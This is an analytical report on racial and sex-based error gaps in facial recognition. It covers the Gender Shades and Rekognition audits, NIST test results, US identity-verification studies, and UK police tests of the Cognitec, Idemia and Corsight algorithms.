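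The results also depended on how the auditors treated uncertain answers. IBM's own version of the test found an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0 percent. IBM counted only answers with more than 99 percent confidence, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology think tank ITIF, cites the difference as evidence that the audits exaggerated the problem. However, IBM's product had been least confident about darker-skinned women in the first audit, so IBM's rule would probably discard more of their photos than anyone else's. A customer who followed this rule might get fewer wrong labels for these women but also more photos with no usable label.

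### Amazon's objections and the reply

Wood responded in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that gender classification and face recognition are separate features built on different technology and training data, so testing one cannot reveal the accuracy of the other. Wood also complained that the auditors had not disclosed their confidence threshold and had used a version of Rekognition that predated a major update in November 2018.

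Amazon had tested the new version itself. On more than 12,000 photos, divided equally by sex and among six ethnic groups, it found no significant difference in the accuracy of gender classification. In a facial recognition test, it compared photos from parliamentary websites with a million other faces and found no false matches at 99 percent confidence.

Buolamwini answered that some customers keep using old versions and default settings, and that software can give a wrong answer with high confidence. She criticised Amazon for giving too little information about its test photos. She also argued that police can use gender labels to narrow a search, though ITIF saw no evidence that police made substantial use of gender classification. About 45 researchers then signed an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft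 AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*. They argued that bias in one system is "cause for concern in the other", as quoted in O'Brien (2019), *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*.

Wood was right that the audit did not measure recognition errors. The researchers claimed only that a gap in face analysis is a reason to check for one in recognition. NIST's 2019 tests found racial gaps in false matches for many algorithms, but they could not easily settle the argument about Rekognition because, according to Wood, nobody could download it for testing outside Amazon's cloud.

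### What the companies did next

By October 2019, the gender classification gap had nearly disappeared at two of the companies named in earlier audits. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested products on photos of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, but 19.1 for Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered.

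The same Microsoft and Amazon products had gaps of about 29 points when they estimated age, and both were least accurate for darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors check. This is plausible, but they had no age results from before the audits, and age was the hardest task for all three products. They also had the products name the celebrities, a task closer to facial recognition. Accuracy was again lowest for darker-skinned women, with gaps of 3.9 points for Microsoft, 6.7 for Amazon and 10.5 for Clarifai. These figures combine wrong names with missing ones, so they are not false match rates either.

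Audits like these can reveal gaps in commercial products and put pressure on the companies that sell them. To measure how often a police force or airport identifies the wrong person, auditors would have to run searches with that organization's own gallery, threshold and type of photo, which outsiders seldom know.

The companies' largest concessions came in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM left the face recognition market. Microsoft said it would not let police use its product until the United States had a federal law on the subject, and Amazon paused police use of its product, Rekognition, for a year. The audits had helped build the case against police use, but their effect on these decisions cannot be separated from that of the protests. Computer Weekly reported that Amazon's pause did not cover groups that use Rekognition to find trafficking victims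 and missing children. In May 2021 Amazon extended the pause "until further notice", according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). Amazon still maintained in June 2024 that it had kept its word, but a former employee alleged in a British lawsuit that it had sold the service to UK police, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

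### How the 34.7 percent figure is misquoted

The New York Times covered *Gender Shades* in February 2018 under the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy". O'Brien correctly describes the first audit as a test of gender classification, but then confuses facial analysis with facial recognition by writing that the second showed Amazon "badly misidentifying darker-hued women". Biometric Update's *Facial analysis still biased, press still confusing it with facial recognition* found the same confusion in 2022 coverage of software that guesses emotions, and the National Academies were still objecting to the misuse of the *Gender Shades* results in 2024.

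The researchers' own presentation made it easier to confuse errors in gender classification with errors in face recognition. *Gender Shades* begins by discussing the danger that police face recognition could lead to a false accusation, but it tests software that labels faces as male or female. In her testimony, Buolamwini reported an error rate of up to 47 percent for women in the darkest-skinned group, little better than guessing, and added that searching thousands or millions of faces involves "much larger odds". But an error rate for a choice between two labels cannot be converted into one for a search. If the paper's 34.7 percent error rate were a false match rate, a search of 10,000 strangers would return about 3,470 of them, making the system unusable.

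The audit found that one product in 2017 labeled as men 34.7 percent of the darker-skinned women in a set of politicians. It grouped people by skin type, not race, and tested whether software could classify their gender, not whether it could identify them. People who have heard that face recognition misidentifies a third of Black women are therefore mistaken about what the audit found. This complicates research on whether knowing about error rates reduces trust, since some people may distrust face recognition because of an error rate for a different task.

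## Large tests on fixed sets of photographs

The early audits used too few faces to measure how often a product confuses one person with another. A good algorithm might wrongly match two strangers only once in tens of thousands of comparisons, so testers need a huge number of photographs and must know who is in each one. Few organisations outside government have such a collection. NIST gets its photographs from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, and runs competing algorithms on the same images. It keeps the photographs secret, which makes it hard for developers to tune their software to them. The results are the best evidence on how recognition errors vary with race and sex, but they come mostly from good photographs and from galleries that no police force uses.

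### NIST's 2019 report

In December 2019, Grother and colleagues published results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers, a majority of the industry. They used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from four collections. Most of the algorithms were commercial, but some were prototypes that differed from anything on sale. According to NIST, only a few earlier studies had looked for group differences in verification, and none had in search.

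| Collection | Photo quality | Group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshots taken in the United States | Good | Race, sex, age |
| Applicants for immigration benefits | Good | Country of birth, sex, age |
| Visa applicants | Good | Country of birth, sex, age |
| Travelers entering the United States | Poorer | Country of birth, sex, age |

None of the images came from social media or surveillance video. For the three collections without race labels, the team compared people from 24 countries in seven regions.

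With the same algorithm and threshold, the false match rate often varied between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In the immigration application photos, it was usually highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. If an algorithm wrongly matched photos of different Eastern Europeans once in 100,000 comparisons, a rate 100 times higher would mean one wrong match in every 1,000 comparisons for people from the worst-affected country.

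In the American mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates. Black and Asian people also had elevated rates, and which of the two groups had the higher rate depended on sex and on the algorithm. Women had more false matches than men across algorithms and collections, but this gap was smaller than the racial gap. Children and elderly people had more false matches than middle-aged adults.

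Some algorithms developed in Asia were an exception. Several from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, and the usual gap between Asian and white faces was missing or reversed. Grother called this an encouraging sign that more diverse training data might help, but noted that the study had not examined causes.

Missed matches varied much less, usually by a factor of less than 3, and the pattern differed between algorithms. In mugshots, Asian and American Indian people had more missed matches than Black and white people. In the border photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had more, especially if they were older. Police take mugshots with a standard set-up meant to work for people of every race, whereas border photos often don't meet quality standards.

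To test police-style searches, the team used an FBI set of 1.6 million mugshots. According to a NIST annex, some trials searched for equal numbers of women and men, while others kept the collection's natural mix of people. Black women had higher false positive rates than other groups.

However, some developers submitted highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable gap in false positives. They may have removed the gap by adjusting each score based on the probe's other scores, which a verification algorithm cannot do.

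### The industry's reply

Companies and their supporters, including the think tank ITIF, answered that the best algorithms showed little bias and that error rates were tiny for everybody. ITIF had also criticised the earlier audits.

NIST's own findings partly support the claim about the best algorithms. NIST announced that the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate. This doesn't mean that all accurate search algorithms are equitable, and the finding doesn't cover verification, where more recent results show large demographic gaps even in the most accurate systems.

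Whether a low false match rate is low enough depends on how the system is used. According to the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, nearly all country-to-country comparisons outside Somalia gave false match rates below 1 percent, and only four of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots exceeded 1 percent for any race or sex. These figures don't contradict NIST's, since a rate can be 100 times another and still be below 1 percent. But 1 percent is a very lenient standard, more than 300 times the overall rate of 0.003 percent at which NIST now compares verification algorithms. In a gallery of 10,000 similar people, it would produce about 100 wrong matches per search.

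The trade group also cites an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.025 percent for Black men, or one in 4,000. This supports the industry's argument fairly well for verification, because a man using a stranger's passport at a gate would rarely get through. It supports the argument poorly for search. If police used the same threshold to search a gallery of 10,000 Black men, the search formula gives a false alarm in about 92 percent of searches for someone who is not there. The police could raise the threshold, but they would then miss more of the people they were looking for.

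### Verification results since 2019

Face recognition has become much more accurate since the 2019 report. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2026) reports that the leading search algorithm missed only 0.15 percent of people in a gallery of more than 10 million, at a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. But a 2022 follow-up by NIST, NISTIR 8429, confirmed that large gaps between demographic groups persisted across algorithms and proposed ways to summarise them, according to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026). Grother (2024), in a presentation on travel documents, still listed false positives across demographic groups as a problem that many developers had not solved.

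NIST now publishes its verification results in a continually updated table. Developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms by March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. NIST breaks down each algorithm's false matches by region of birth, sex and age group, with the overall false match rate fixed at 0.003 percent.

The Federation of American Scientists analysed the March 2025 version of this table and averaged the results for the ten most accurate systems.

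| Comparison | Average ratio of false match rates |
|---|---|
| People born in West Africa to people born in Eastern Europe | about 23 |
| Women to men | about 4.6 |
| People over 65 to people aged 20 to 35 | about 2.9 |

For the most accurate system, the West African ratio was about 17. The gap was much wider when race, sex and age were combined. This system wrongly matched Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000 comparisons, and West African women over 65 about once in 50. The Federation puts the ratio between these rates at 358. That figure compares the two most extreme of many groups, so it describes the worst case and not the typical gap between Black and white people.

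Some of these ratios may be too high. Small groups give noisy estimates, and a ratio of two noisy estimates is noisier still. Cameras and lighting can also differ between countries. If one man appears in the records under two names, the test counts a correct match between his photos as a false match. The Federation notes that such errors in the records may be more common in some countries than in others.

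Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation that in practice the racial gap is a factor of about 1.5. That figure might be true of some products and uses. But the Federation cites it as a personal communication and gives no data on the groups, photos or threshold behind it, so it cannot outweigh NIST's measurements.

The Federation followed successive versions of eight companies' products. The gaps by race, sex and age narrowed in products from Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing (ROC) and grew in those from the Chinese company SenseTime. Results for the other companies were mixed. An agency therefore cannot assume that a newer or more accurate product will be fairer.

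The table also covers missed matches, for which NIST compares medium-quality photos from airport immigration with good portraits. The differences between regions are still relatively small. Age can matter a great deal. In a separate search test with a gallery of 1.6 million, Clearview AI's 2024 algorithm missed 15.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men whose gallery photo dated from their early teens and whose search photo was taken ten years later. Grother (2026) reported these figures in *Face Recognition*, a talk in June, and added that men were easier to recognise than women outside the teenage years.

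### The current search table

NIST's search table, updated in December 2025, is based on a gallery of 727,975 border photos of 349,746 people. NIST searches the gallery using 858,098 higher-quality photos, similar to visa portraits, of 654,431 people, only some of whom are in the gallery. It divides people into eight groups by sex and four regions of birth, and sets each algorithm's threshold so that Eastern European women have a false alarm rate of about 0.2 percent.

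Differences in false match rates between groups can depend heavily on the algorithm. In NIST's annotated example, one algorithm's false match rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

These ratios depend partly on who is in the gallery, so NIST warns against applying them to other galleries. This gallery has 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. Compared with an Eastern European woman, an East Asian woman has more than three times as many chances to match a stranger from her own group, and a West African woman has fewer than half as many.

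The search formula allows a rough correction. A ratio of 200 implies that about 40 percent of searches for East Asian women gave a false alarm, and a ratio of 19 implies about 4 percent for West African women. After adjusting for the different group sizes, the underlying false match rate would be about 75 times the Eastern European rate for East Asian women and about 50 times for West African women.

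| Women born in | Number in gallery | False alarm ratio | Estimated ratio of underlying false match rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 27,994 | 1 | 1 |
| East Asia | 94,115 | about 200 | about 75 |
| West Africa | 10,675 | about 19 | about 50 |

Like the formula, this estimate fails for algorithms that adjust their scores. Still, it shows that the raw table can make the gap for Black women look much smaller than it would be in a gallery with equal numbers from each group.

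Grother charts the results for dozens of search algorithms, including ones from Clearview AI, Idemia, NEC and ROC. With one algorithm, about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women wrongly returned another East Asian woman, roughly 30 times the rate NIST had set for Eastern European women. Grother advises operators to avoid algorithms whose false positive rates vary between groups and to ask developers to fix the problem.

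### What the tests show about Latino people

Neither the search table nor the mugshot labels identify Latino people, so NIST's best evidence on them comes from charts of verification results by country of birth, which include Mexico, El Salvador and Nicaragua. Grother's talk includes one of these charts, for an algorithm that the Slovak company Innovatrics submitted in 2023. The rates below come from comparing immigration application photos of different men aged 20 to 35 from the same country.

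| Country of birth | False match rate | Compared with Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 1 |
| Nicaragua | about 1 in 6,600 | 3.6 times |
| El Salvador | about 1 in 3,800 | 6 times |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 | 9 times |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | 15 times |

With this algorithm, men from the three Latin American countries had more false matches than Polish men but fewer than Ghanaian men. Women had higher rates, at about 1 in 10,000 for Poland, 1 in 1,300 for Mexico and 1 in 850 for Nigeria. The exact ratios are uncertain, partly because another chart in the same talk gives about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men.

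The algorithm also wrongly matched Mexican men with Salvadoran men about once in 5,000 comparisons, far more often than it matched either group with Polish men. A search for a Mexican man would therefore be more likely to return a false match if the gallery contained many Salvadorans. This also makes the mugshot data harder to interpret, because they list many Latino people as white. Pairs of Latino men would raise the "white" false match rate, but pairs of one Latino man and one non-Latino white man would lower it, so the combined rate could be higher or lower than the rate for non-Latino white people.

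Not every algorithm has a gap between Mexican and Polish men. One that the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020 had nearly the same false match rate for young men from Mexico (1 in 5,900) and Poland (1 in 5,800). Its rate for Chinese men was about 1 in 76,000, so it falsely matched Polish men about 13 times as often as Chinese men, the reverse of the usual pattern.

The earlier FairFace figures for a commercial system show a pattern similar to the Innovatrics chart, with the relative rate for Latino faces (0.7) between those for white (0.3) and Black (1.0) faces. In the FairFace test, annotators judged who was Latino, whereas NIST used country of birth.

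Some evidence suggests that Latino people have more false matches than white people, but it is much more limited than the evidence for Black people. The charts do not include people from Cuba, the Dominican Republic or Puerto Rico, or those born in the United States to Latino families. Immigrants from Mexico and El Salvador cannot represent all Latino people, who differ widely in ancestry and appearance.

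### Two academic tests from 2026

In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, published in November 2026, Zeno Geradts of the Netherlands Forensic Institute tested one commercial system and seven open-source ones. Geradts generated images of 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups, with each person appearing in passport photos, everyday scenes, simulated CCTV stills and video. This let Geradts vary the image quality while keeping the people the same, which is hard to do with real photographs.

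On passport photos, false match rates were almost the same for all groups. On CCTV stills and video, the rates for South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces were two to three times the average, and those for European faces were close to zero. The order of the groups was similar for all the systems. The newest system was the most accurate on everyday scenes and CCTV stills. On video, however, it had the largest group differences in a different measure, the strength of evidence that a score provides.

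In court cases, forensic experts may convert a similarity score into a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the score is 1,000 times as likely if the photos show the same person as if they show two different people. When Geradts used the same conversion for everyone, it overstated the evidence for groups with high false match rates and understated it for Europeans. The most extreme groups differed by a factor of about five. A court could therefore give too much weight to a match for a South Asian suspect even if the system worked well on average.

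The finding that groups hardly differ on passport photos seems to conflict with NIST's results for good portraits. This may be because Geradts removed artificial people who looked too much alike, and such look-alikes are the most likely to produce false matches. Geradts also used a much looser threshold than NIST, at one false match in 1,000. Real faces did show a gap in good photos from a collection called RFW, where the group with the most false matches had 6 to 19 times as many as the group with the fewest, and white faces had by far the lowest rate.

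The artificial faces may also have exaggerated some differences. The image generator made people in some groups look too similar, and Geradts discarded 70 percent of the West African candidates as near-duplicates, compared with 26 percent of the Northern European ones. With a second generator, the differences in the strength of evidence were about half as large. The direction of the bias is therefore more reliable than its size. The ranking of the groups also varied, with Black faces having fewer false matches than average in one collection of real photos and more in another.

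Geradts also tested a way to reduce the gap without knowing anyone's race. The software compares each probe with a reference set of 600 other faces, then judges a score by how unusual it is for that probe. If the probe resembles many people, a high score counts for less. On RFW, this reduced the ratio between the highest and lowest groups from a range of 6 to 19 to a range of 4 to 9. The result supports the idea that search algorithms can use the rest of the gallery to narrow racial gaps.

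In March 2026, Öztürk and colleagues examined nine multimodal language models, which are general AI models that accept pictures as well as text. They asked each model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely two photos were to show the same person, and excluded one model because it gave only two different scores. They measured the rest by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common.

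Öztürk and colleagues found that the best model, which was specially trained on faces, had an equal error rate of 5.1 percent on the IJB-C collection. The best general model had a rate of 8.5 percent. On RFW, which has fewer images of each person, these rates rose to 29 and 34 percent, and two models did little better than guessing. The models were far worse at the task than dedicated face recognition software. They were small, open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are limited evidence about the largest commercial models.

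On the IJB-C dataset, white people had the highest equal error rate in five of the eight models, unlike the usual pattern in face recognition. But each group's equal error rate uses a different threshold, while most real systems use the same threshold for everyone. The sample was also uneven, with about 5,000 comparisons between white people and only 670 between people labeled African. Some of the least accurate models looked fair because they made many errors for every group. The result is a reason to test such models separately, but it doesn't show that AI has generally stopped making more errors for Black people.

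### What these photographs leave out

NIST's demographic tables use photographs from border and immigration offices, but police often have to use much worse ones, and accuracy can fall quickly. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the system that did best on mugshots missed about one match in 500, but it missed about one in 30 when comparing kiosk photos with visa photos. Kiosk photos are still better than many images from security cameras.

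Poor images can also cause more false matches, because the software may rate two equally poor photos of different people as similar. Grother shows two images of strangers, each 32 by 24 pixels, that got a high similarity score after they were enlarged. False matches also became more common as faces turned away from the camera.

It is unclear how much poor images widen the gap between groups. With Geradts's artificial people, the differences appeared mainly in the simulated CCTV and video. With real FairFace photos, the ratio between the highest and lowest groups rose only slightly when the images were degraded to CCTV quality, from 2.8–3.6 to 3.2–3.9 across the seven open-source systems. Geradts set a new threshold for each type of image of the artificial people, so those results don't show how many extra false matches would occur if an operator kept the threshold that worked for good photographs.

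A test that counts only successful comparisons can also leave out difficult faces by accident. At its default setting, the commercial system in Geradts's study failed to find a face in 22 percent of the artificial images, mostly CCTV stills and video in which the faces were small. Leaving out those failures would have excluded many of the images that police struggle with most.

The gallery also matters. A local police gallery in the United States would have a very different mix of people from NIST's, and companies such as Clearview AI search billions of internet images, with far more photos of some people than of others. NIST does not test algorithms on the companies' own galleries, so it cannot detect gaps that those galleries cause. Companies also choose whether to submit their algorithms, and some do not.

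NIST's demographic tests measure the algorithm's output but not how people act on it. Grother and colleagues advise agencies to know the error rates of the particular algorithm they use, and preferably to measure those rates on their own images.

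## Tests of the systems agencies buy

Some agencies have paid for tests of a particular product in conditions closer to their own, with a realistic camera or app, database and threshold. The testers have to know who each person is, so they recruit volunteers, usually a few hundred and at most a few thousand. The results are a better guide to real use than NIST's but much less precise, especially for small groups.

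### Remote identity checks in the United States

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs such tests with the Maryland Test Facility, whose researchers helped find the large skin-tone gap in old face detectors. One DHS programme covers remote identity checks, which let people open a bank account or claim a government benefit without visiting an office. The user photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. Software then checks that the document is genuine, that the two faces match and that the selfie shows a live person rather than something like a printed photo.

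DHS tests these three steps separately. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested them together, in partnership with the General Services Administration, a federal agency. Participants used their own phones in their own surroundings, so the test included cheap cameras, bad lighting and people who take poor pictures.

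The agency recruited 3,991 people who completed every check. They described themselves as Asian American or Pacific Islander, American Indian, Black, Hispanic/LatinX (the study's label for Latino people) or white. They also picked their own skin tone from the Monk scale, a chart of ten shades. Each person tried five commercial products in random order, without learning whether any product had accepted their pictures. The study replaces the products' names with animal names, so agencies cannot look up a product they are considering.

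Fatima and colleagues counted how often each product rejected a genuine person for any reason. This rate is broader than a false non-match rate, because a product might reject someone over a blurred licence without comparing the faces. To decide whether a gap was larger than chance would produce, they drew 1,000 random resamples of the participants and noted the largest deviation of any group in each. They used these deviations to set a margin around the product's overall rejection rate, and called the product inequitable if any group's rate fell outside it.

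| Product | Overall rejection rate | Range that counts as equal treatment | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders (fewer rejections) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black people and people with the darkest skin tones (more rejections) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

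Dingo rejected more than one in five Black participants. Hedgehog rejected more than half of all participants, so its lack of a significant gap is not a reason to choose it. Results for Latino participants were within the range for all five products, which is one of the few direct findings about Latino people in any face recognition test.

But the ranges are so wide that Marmot could have rejected 14 percent of one group and 7 percent of another and still have counted as equitable. Only 576 participants chose the four darkest skin tones, and small groups like this one widen the range for every group. Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger rejected these participants at rates close to the upper limit but within it. Together with Dingo's result, this suggests that darker-skinned people may have more trouble with most of these products, though the study had too few darker-skinned participants to be sure.

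The study could not separate failures of face matching from failures of the camera, the document check or the test for a live person. It also left out people who gave up partway, who may have had the most trouble. It measured only wrongful rejections, so it does not show whether impostors could pass more easily as members of some groups than of others.

### The British police database

British police forces search the Police National Database about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of its test results. The searches compare a picture from a source such as a security camera or doorbell with about 19 million photographs of people in police custody. Cognitec supplies the software, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports how it performed for different groups.

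The laboratory (NPL) used 401 volunteers whom the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, had photographed in 2022. Most came from agencies for actors and extras, and the youngest were police cadets. The volunteers included 111 Black, 98 Asian and 168 white people, with no separate category for Latino people. For the gallery, NPL took about 180,000 real custody photographs, with about 30,000 of women and 30,000 of men from each of the Asian, Black and white groups. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers who were not.

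Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Differences between groups appeared when NPL applied a threshold. In the table, the hit rate is the share of searches that found a person who was in the gallery, and the other columns give the false positive identification rate (FPIR). All values are percentages.

| Threshold | Hit rate | FPIR, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
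|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

At a threshold of 0.80, Black men had a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, so the 5.5 percent rate for Black people comes almost entirely from women. Asian men had a higher rate than Asian women (5.3 versus 3.0 percent), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

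Press reports said that the software produced false positives almost 100 times as often for Black women as for white women. This is true at a setting of 0.80, where the rates were 9.9 and 0.1 percent, but the ratio is very imprecise. The rate for all white people was 0.04 percent with a standard error of 0.04 points, as expected if a single white volunteer had caused all of the group's false positives. The ratio between Black and white women was about 12 at 0.75 and about 5 at 0.70, although Black women had far more false positives at those settings than at 0.80. The gap between white people and the other two groups is not in doubt (p < 0.001).

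The strictest setting, 0.90, removed the false alarms but created a racial gap in how often the software found volunteers. It found 97.9 percent of Asian, 91.3 percent of white and 86.9 percent of Black volunteers.

A false match in this kind of search mainly threatens the person whose custody photograph the search returns. NPL therefore calculated whose photographs would be returned if the people police searched for had the same mix of race and sex as people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9 percent of the top-ranked false candidates, although they were 1 percent of the people arrested. Asian men would be 27 percent, compared with 7 percent of arrests, and white men would be 29 percent, compared with 69 percent of arrests. If police instead searched for equal numbers from each group, Black women would be 37 percent of the false candidates. NPL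 concluded that whom the police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

The rates would be different again in the real database, which holds over 100 times as many photographs as the test gallery and presumably does not have equal numbers from each group. If its make-up matched the arrest figures, it would contain about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test gallery did, and over 400 times as many of white men. According to the search formula, false alarms at a given threshold would rise for everyone, but much more for white men. The gap in the laboratory is good evidence that the algorithm confuses Black women with one another more easily, but officers cannot use it to work out how often a search of the real database goes wrong.

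The volunteers' photographs were also better than most crime-scene images. The faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and many of the volunteers were looking straight at the camera.

### The dispute over the threshold

The Home Office upgraded the database's search software in 2021. The first warnings came the next year, well before NPL's report, when Home Office tests found more false positives for women than for men and different results for different racial groups. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey used police documents to reconstruct what happened next.

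The Home Office commissioned NPL's test in the winter of 2023. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a stricter threshold that greatly reduced the bias. Forces then complained about getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned any possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent, and one document said that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit". The council reversed the change the following month.

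The forces' complaint is hard to judge because nobody has published how many of the lost matches were correct. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the hit rate only from 99 to 92 percent, but the fall in real searches was far steeper. Pictures from street cameras may give lower scores even for the right person, or many of the earlier matches may have been false. A sample of old searches with known outcomes could have distinguished between these explanations.

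The public learned of the bias on 4 December 2025, when the Home Office published NPL's report. The Home Office said that, at the setting police use, the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It would not disclose the setting, but said that more than 99 percent of searches at that setting find the right person when that person is in the gallery. In NPL's test, the hit rate reached 99 percent only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women was at least 10 percent. If the Home Office based its figure on that test, police are probably using a setting with large gaps between groups.

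The Home Office's main defence is that trained staff and then an investigating officer check every possible match, and that a match is only a lead. NPL did not test how well the staff and officers reject wrong matches. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to look into the matter.

Other officials objected mostly to the secrecy. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had heard about the bias only the week before. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this "disappointing", given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. It adds that any perception of bias can make mistrust worse.

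Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee local forces, were harsher. Their association, the APCC (2025), said the technology had gone into use without adequate safeguards. It acknowledged there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but attributed this more to "luck" than "design". By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although a case would be counted only if a force noticed and reported it. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept the bias.

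### The replacement algorithm

The tested version of Cognitec's software dates from 2020, and the company has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has instead bought an algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and custody photographs as the Cognitec test, so the two products are easy to compare.

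Idemia's algorithm made no errors at all at the right setting. The lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and the highest for a false one was 3,051. Any threshold between those numbers therefore separates the two perfectly, for every group. At much looser settings some differences appeared, but they were smaller than Cognitec's:

| Algorithm and setting | FPIR, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
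|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec at 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Idemia at 2212 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Idemia at 2010 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 6.3% | 6.6% | 9.1% |

None of the racial differences in Idemia's rows is statistically significant. At a very strict setting, with an overall hit rate of 95 percent, the algorithm found 90.2 percent of Black women and 95.3 percent of Black men, a statistically significant difference.

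This is strong evidence that the new algorithm is better and fairer than the old one, but weaker evidence that the gap has gone. The test had 60 Black women. Even if none of them triggers a false alarm, the share of all Black women who would could be as high as about 5 percent (the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval). Repeated searches for the same 60 women do little to narrow this range, since a woman who resembles nobody in the gallery will usually pass every time. The real database also offers many more chances to find a lookalike than the test gallery.

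A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says only that at some settings the algorithm has no significant variation between groups. The *Summary*'s statement is accurate, but the spokesperson's leaves out the threshold, which the whole dispute was about.

The volunteers had originally come together for a test of a third product, NEC's NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reported the results. According to a police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, NeoFace showed no variation between groups in retrospective searches or when officers photographed someone on the street. In live face recognition, the differences were not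 significant at some settings.

### Live face recognition in Essex

A live system is harder to test because people are moving and not posing for the camera. The Metropolitan Police ran ten live trials between 2016 and 2019, and South Wales Police ran 69 between 2017 and 2020. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’ with inadequate safeguards* notes that the London trials targeted people the police were actually looking for, unlike tests with volunteers. Police can count the false alerts in such a trial but not the wanted people who walk past unrecognised.

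In 2022, volunteers for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) walked past police cameras about ten times each during five real deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. NPL kept the video and can replay it through other companies' software. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives the results for the system that Essex Police uses. NPL searched for the volunteers in a watchlist of 180,000 photographs, far larger than any the police use, because a smaller one would have produced too few false alerts to study.

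| Threshold | Hit rate | False alerts | Volunteers with a false alert | FPIR, white | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 48 | 27 | 0.12% | 3.52% | 5.02% |
| 50 | 92% | 21 | 10 | 0.00% | 1.71% | 2.67% |
| 55 | 89% | 7 | 3 | 0.00% | 0.54% | 0.83% |
| 60 | 87% | 2 | 1 | 0.00% | 0.18% | 0.33% |

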